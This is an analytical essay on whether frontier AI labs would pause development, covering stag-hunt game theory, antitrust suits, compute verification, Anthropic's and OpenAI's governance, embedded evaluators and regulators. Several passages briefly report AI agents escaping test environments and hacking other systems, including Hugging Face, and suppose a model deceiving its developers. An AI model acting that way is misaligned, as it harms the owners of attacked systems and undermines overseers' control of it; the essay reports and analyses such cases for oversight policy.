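A lab does better to rush if its rival rushes (0.35, against 0.2 for holding back). If the rival holds back, the lab does better to hold back too (0.675, against 0.5 for rushing), even with no treaty forcing it to. On these numbers, a lab should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 46% chance that its rival will.

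This is why Carlsmith worries about self-fulfilling prophecies. If each side declares that the other will obviously cheat, neither thinks cooperation is likely enough to justify stopping, and they race although neither wanted to.

However, this result doesn't hold if your government thinks a world led by its rival is as bad as extinction, and so gives it a value of 0. If the world that nobody rushed to lead is again worth the midpoint, 0.5, holding back together is worth 0.45 and rushing alone is still worth 0.5. Your government then does better to rush whatever its rival does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith adds a worse case, in which a player doesn't believe in the danger and would rush even if everyone else agreed to slow down.

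Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, may be too optimistic in arguing that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Restraint is rational for a government that takes extinction seriously and could accept its rival's success. But Amodei's first reason for not stopping is that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and for anyone who holds that view strongly enough, Carlsmith's stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

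Carlsmith thinks a well-coordinated world would delay superintelligence for years. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. Even if safe superintelligence would end both, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks researchers could easily achieve that for at least the first few years.

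He worries more about the real world, where a badly designed restraint could concentrate power in whoever runs it or unwisely give an advantage to authoritarian governments. He is more hopeful about regulation within a single country, where the state can hold every company to the same standard and have a neutral third party certify compliance. He would rather have a rule that applies at each new level of capability, with a way to approve the next step, than one long pause after which the race resumes.

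### Asking for brakes

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on technical methods and rules that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI takes over more of its own development.

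The signatories asked for the means to slow down, but did not ask anyone to do so yet. They reasonably argued that such means would be useful even to people who disagree about when to use them. The signatories include Amodei, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, which made it harder for any lab to claim that only outsiders were worried.

In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". That accurately describes 2026, but several of the signatories could have ordered a pause at their own companies, or at least argued for one from a very senior position. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

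Two months later, Amodei proposed three steps. Anthropic immediately committed to the first, giving embedded evaluators ongoing access to the company. In the second, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", and would need ways to check compliance. The steps need not come in that order.

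Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would provide more time without the labs losing commercial advantage or America losing its lead. This makes the plan easier to support, but it also makes that support weak evidence that a lab is willing to stop, since a company gives up little by endorsing a slowdown that leaves its position unchanged.

Rival companies responded quickly. Within days, Connor Martin wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, that the industry's competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei had said coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would not wait for one.

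### The law against agreeing

By 20 September, about a week after Amodei's essay appeared, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The plaintiffs rely on the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrict competition, and base their case on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about the waiver and Altman's reply. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the alleged harm is that people who pay for AI subscriptions could lose out if the companies jointly slow development.

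The plaintiffs treat the responses of Altman and Musk's company as part of an actual agreement to slow down. But a public expression of support falls far short of an enforceable agreement, and the companies kept releasing stronger models that autumn.

The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration described the request as an attempt to keep competitors out. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose another structure for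 safety talks.

Asking for both is consistent, because a law takes time to pass and an exemption could let companies act in the meantime. But the critics have a point that a broad exemption would let the market leaders, rather than Congress, set the speed limit for everyone. Those leaders would gain from any limit that kept smaller rivals from catching up. A narrow exemption would address much of this suspicion if a regulator had to approve the limits and they expired after a fixed time.

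Antitrust law may be a smaller obstacle than the companies suggest. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that they already have several legal ways to work together on safety, with different degrees of protection and oversight. His argument gives less support to agreements to slow down, because a joint limit on how fast products improve is harder to defend than joint safety work.

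Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. It does not prevent one company from slowing down by itself, so the kind of pause Irving proposes needs no waiver. A lab that cites the law as its reason for not stopping is implying that it would stop only as part of an agreement.

### Checking that rivals have stopped

Any agreement also needs a way to check that the other side is keeping it. Among American labs, outside evaluators with good access could do much of the checking. Between the United States and China, inspectors would have to rely largely on monitoring computing power. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips from a few suppliers, and Carlsmith considers this a promising point of control.

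Better algorithms are much harder to monitor, because a small team can work on them almost anywhere. They also make every hidden chip more useful. For example, if better methods cut the computing power needed for a given model to a third each year (an invented rate), a secret data centre with a hundredth of what a frontier model needs today could train that model after a little over four years. A treaty that looked secure at first would weaken every year this research went on, which is one reason to doubt that a pause could last for decades.

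*The Closing Window* (June 2026) examines developments that could make it harder for governments to restrain AI later, even if they wanted to. If restraint does get harder with time, a lab's promise to stop once others agree becomes less valuable the longer nobody tries to reach that agreement.

Some critics think a coalition of democracies is the wrong place to start. The peace research institute Toda calls for a United Nations process on verification before the next major leap in capability. The process would draw on the long experience of arms control, where rivals inspected each other without much trust. It would give the power to certify or restrict the most dangerous systems to a body with support beyond any one alliance. Such a body would have more legitimacy with China than a coalition of its rivals, but it would almost certainly take longer to create. The practical advantage of Amodei's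 sequence is that a few companies could start within months if governments allowed it.

### Is "we would stop if others did" a willingness to stop?

Many of the people who say their lab would stop if the others did probably mean it. The stag hunt shows that someone can sincerely prefer that all the labs stop together and still have good reason not to stop alone. But the statement is a very weak commitment, because a lab can repeat it for years while building one model after another. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all said it and meant it, all three could continue without breaking their word, each waiting for another to stop first.

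How much the promise means depends on who the "others" are. If they are the few leading American labs, a handful of executives could meet the condition soon after the law allowed it. If they include every capable developer in the world, the condition may never be met, and the promise is hard to distinguish from a refusal. Anthropic's current policy is more specific, but it requires the company to delay only when it has a clear lead or when every close rival is careful too.

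A lab that was serious about stopping if its competitors did would name the companies that must stop, the work it would halt in return, and the evidence it would accept that they had stopped. After September's lawsuit, it would be wise to propose these terms to legislators instead of directly to its competitors. It would support a law that bound everyone, even if the law let smaller rivals catch up, because a company that supports only limits that preserve its lead is seeking the protection from competition that its critics describe. It would also prepare to stop at short notice by deciding in advance which training runs to end, so that a deal didn't fail while its managers worked this out.

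Amodei has proposed legislation with speed limits, and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI also wants to pace development. The best evidence so far of a lab's willingness to stop is that Anthropic let evaluators in and delayed its next model without waiting for anyone else. But it kept most of its research going during the delay, so it has not yet tried what Irving proposes.

The next step would be a short pause in all frontier training, with a published end date and an invitation to rivals to join. On the invented figures above, a lab that thought there was even a one in ten chance of rivals joining would have enough reason to try it. A lab that says it would stop if others did, but refuses to try such a pause, should be able to say which figure it thinks is wrong.

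## Who decides that a fix is no longer in sight

The people who would choose those figures work for the lab, and many of them own part of it. Concluding that nobody could fix the next model would go against their financial interests and mean giving up on several years of their work. How far three failed repairs should lower a lab's confidence depends on how many failures it expected, and even an honest person with a lot of money at stake will probably find it easy to believe that setbacks are normal.

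### What a stop would cost

Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Before it sold shares to the public, it had $131 billion in cash, about 15% of those commitments, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Anthropic could probably afford a pause of some months, but most of the money it has promised must come from future customers and investors, who presumably expect better models than today's.

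Mowshowitz has read Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public. He interprets it as a plan to "close the loop", meaning to have AI build its own successors, and a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. If he is right, Anthropic's leaders have told investors that the business depends on the step that worries safety researchers most. They would have to disown that plan if they came to think the step could not be made safe.

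OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the same quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). A company that loses more than it takes in depends on investors paying for future models, so a long stop would threaten it sooner.

Both companies had planned to sell shares to the public in what could have been record offerings. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI postponed its offering beyond 2026, saying it would continue its safety efforts first. Anthropic went ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei's concern about AI is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions: "He is not worried enough to delay going public." Two months later, in the same month that Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei delayed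 the training of its next model by six weeks. That counts against Karpf's reading, though such a short delay costs little compared with the sums above.

### The chief executive, the board and the trust

A chief executive can stop a lab faster than anyone else. Amodei didn't need a rival's consent or a new law to delay Anthropic's training run. But his promise that "we would stop" doesn't specify who "we" are. One answer can be found in the company's share structure.

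According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, the president and chair, holds 50.1% of the votes on most other questions, so ordinary investors can never outvote the founders on them. Employees other than the founders get a special class of shares that let them vote only on limited matters.

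If the founders wanted to stop training, angry shareholders could sell or sue, but they could not vote in a new board to restart it. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

The structure is much less useful if the founders want to continue and someone else thinks they should stop. The Trust has no direct power to halt a training run. It would have to replace enough directors, and the new board would then have to overrule or dismiss Amodei. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees, who have the most to lose from a stop, to act together to overrule the Trust, whose trustees are the only people in the structure with nothing to lose from one. He adds that the Trust looks like a body for good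 corporate governance rather than for AI safety, although Anthropic lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise.

At OpenAI the nearest equivalent is the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In September 2024 OpenAI gave the committee, together with the full board, authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. That authority covers releases, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, and a lab that doubts whether alignment is solvable has to decide whether to continue training.

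OpenAI's history also suggests that a board's formal powers can fail. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, and reinstated him within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Although the dispute was not about an unsafe model, a board that ordered a lab to stop would need many employees, who also hold shares, to agree.

### Staff who object or leave

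Employees can refuse to work on a model, complain inside the company, or resign and explain why. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and explained why. ABC News reports that, after his warning, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed that AI development needs to slow down. The resignation clearly drew attention, but Amodei gave other reasons for his own change of mind, so it is hard to know how much the resignation contributed.

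Resignations also change who is left to judge whether a fix is possible. Suppose 30 of a lab's 100 alignment researchers think a fix is out of reach, and ten of them quit in protest. The pessimists' share falls from 30% to 22%, though the models haven't changed. The lab's leaders might then honestly report that their experts had become more optimistic.

On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

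Korbak, Wang and Balesni give a different account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies. Korbak was the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and they say OpenAI was writing its rules for such contacts as the work went on. Balesni was negotiating with other companies over commitments to keep models' written reasoning readable, and they say directors and senior executives knew about it. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it did not. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking a story about new model designs to the press.

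Outsiders are unlikely to settle whether OpenAI had grounds for the dismissals under its rules, because much of the dispute is about what the company's norms allowed at the time. Either way, the researchers' main worry is that if people lost their jobs over how they handled outside evaluators, their former colleagues may decide it is safer not to talk to evaluators at all.

The letter also contains a condition for stopping, which is rare in published work by lab researchers. Korbak and colleagues write that frontier models are getting harder to monitor through their reasoning. They argue that as long as labs rely on such monitoring for safety, no lab should go ahead with developments that weaken it further. A lab could check this condition with measurements, and it would apply before anyone had proved that a model was misaligned.

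A large group of staff has more protection than three people do. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees among the signatories of the July statement on pacing, about a third of the total. OpenAI could hardly dismiss them all. But signing a request for the means to slow down takes much less courage than threatening to stop work.

### Evaluators with a desk inside the lab

Embedded evaluators are supposed to judge with the same knowledge as the staff but without owning the company. Anthropic committed to the idea in September and Altman promised to follow, but they have carried it out very differently.

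In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and access to its internal tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can demand redactions in categories fixed beforehand, and it decides what falls into them. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) explains that Anthropic has three levels of evaluator. At the lowest level, Anthropic chooses what evaluators see and must approve what they publish. At the middle level, evaluators can publish without approval and say whether they thought a redaction was justified. METR is the only evaluator at the top level, where evaluators have the same right to publish and also get access similar to an employee's.

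OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November. The table compares the terms for two of them with METR's terms at Anthropic. It draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
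|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people, from October 2026 | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team has, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected alignment tests |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved | Not stated |
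| Limits on publishing | Redactions in set categories | Redactions of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions of non-public material, and no results on internal-only models |

The other two assessors at OpenAI are METR, which will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. METR's assignment is directly relevant here because it concerns training and lets METR set its own priorities within the access it has. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work.

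Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read employees' internal messages. She says conversations with staff help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

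Korbak and colleagues had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR or to narrow outsiders' access. OpenAI still works with METR. The access is narrower than Altman promised, though he made that promise before anyone had worked out the details, and OpenAI presents the programme as a first phase.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most for a decision to stop. Suppose Transluce found that an unreleased model was deceiving its developers and that no repair had worked. It could give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee but not to the public, so the public would be unable to ask why training had continued.

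None of these published terms lets an evaluator block a release or a training run. Evaluators can sometimes create pressure by embarrassing a company. NPR reports that METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research led to calls for regulation. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the scheme "may not amount to much" if findings have little influence on development decisions.

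Karpf doubts that the evaluators will stay independent. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators are no longer independent if Anthropic or its investors pay them that much, and that if they earn a fifth as much for the same work at the next desk, they will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Enron's with Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

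Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) addresses the most obvious conflicts of interest by requiring that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially. METR fits this rule better than Accenture, a consulting firm Anthropic also uses, because Anthropic pays Accenture directly. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or from government, but neither source exists yet. Until one does, Karpf's comparison with Enron's auditor is somewhat persuasive. The rule also doesn't address evaluators who hope to work for the company later, although OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes provisions on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

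### Regulators and courts

A government does not need a lab's permission to stop it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). OpenAI's third-quarter revenue would amount to $40 billion over a full year, so its largest fine would be $1.2 billion. The company's operations lost about that much every ten days in that quarter. Exclusion from the European market would hurt OpenAI far more, but the company could still train models in California.

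The Commission may not have authority over the summer's incidents. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Commission can act only once a model is on the market, which is too late for a danger that appears during training. The opposing argument is that a test is no longer just research when the agent breaks into someone else's computers.

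A court could go further. On 12 November several nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits want to block further development of the most advanced models. Their suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

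Such an order would be the broadest stop anyone has imposed on the labs. A judge would first have to decide that business law covers harm that has not yet happened, which seems unlikely. Because this suit and September's antitrust suit both rely on executives' public statements, a lab's lawyers might reasonably advise executives not to talk about the danger.

The American government relies mostly on companies' cooperation. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test their models before release for cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons risks (Desmarais, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to US government AI testing programme*). Those tests mainly cover misuse and would not show that alignment was failing. In August, the White House finished a wider framework for reviewing advanced models. Semafor describes the reviews as voluntary, and Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: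 White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. The public therefore cannot see what result, if any, would lead officials to ask a company to stop.

President Trump said in November that he did not mind guardrails, but later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). His government may be more willing to act than these remarks suggest. If Parekh's account of June is right, it has already forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models for a time. But if the government acts without published rules, it can also decline to act without explaining why.

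### Whether only the labs know enough

Karpf mainly objects to letting companies set their own pace at all. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He thinks every part of Amodei's plan benefits Anthropic, and that the company can revise any part that gets in its way. Anthropic's removal of its general duty to pause is a good example of what he fears. Amodei has since proposed a law requiring embedded evaluators, which partly answers the objection, but Karpf also thinks it is a mistake to let the industry shape its own regulation.

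The labs' best argument for deciding themselves when a fix is no longer in sight is that nobody else knows enough to judge. Korbak and colleagues, who have no reason to flatter OpenAI, write that the people working on safety there "see risks before anyone else". Anthropic acknowledges that evaluators understand less about a company's systems than the company does, and says it wants to close that gap. A regulator who misread the evidence might halt a safe project, or approve a dangerous one because its paperwork was complete.

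This is a strong argument for having experts inside the labs, but a weak one for letting the labs make the final decision. Bank supervisors also know less about a bank than its managers do, but they can demand its records and forbid a practice until the bank shows that the practice is sound. The managers therefore have to use their better knowledge to persuade the supervisors.

The labs also have the least advantage on the most important question, which is how to interpret the evidence. In its November assessment, METR found that Anthropic's researchers, like its own, were very unsure about this. If the labs' researchers do not know either, the decision depends on how much risk is acceptable, and building a model does not give its developers special authority to decide that.

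Someone outside the lab who decides that a fix is no longer in sight would still need the power to act on that decision. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators. EconoTimes lists the evaluators' funding, access and independence among the proposal's subjects, but not the power to halt a training run.
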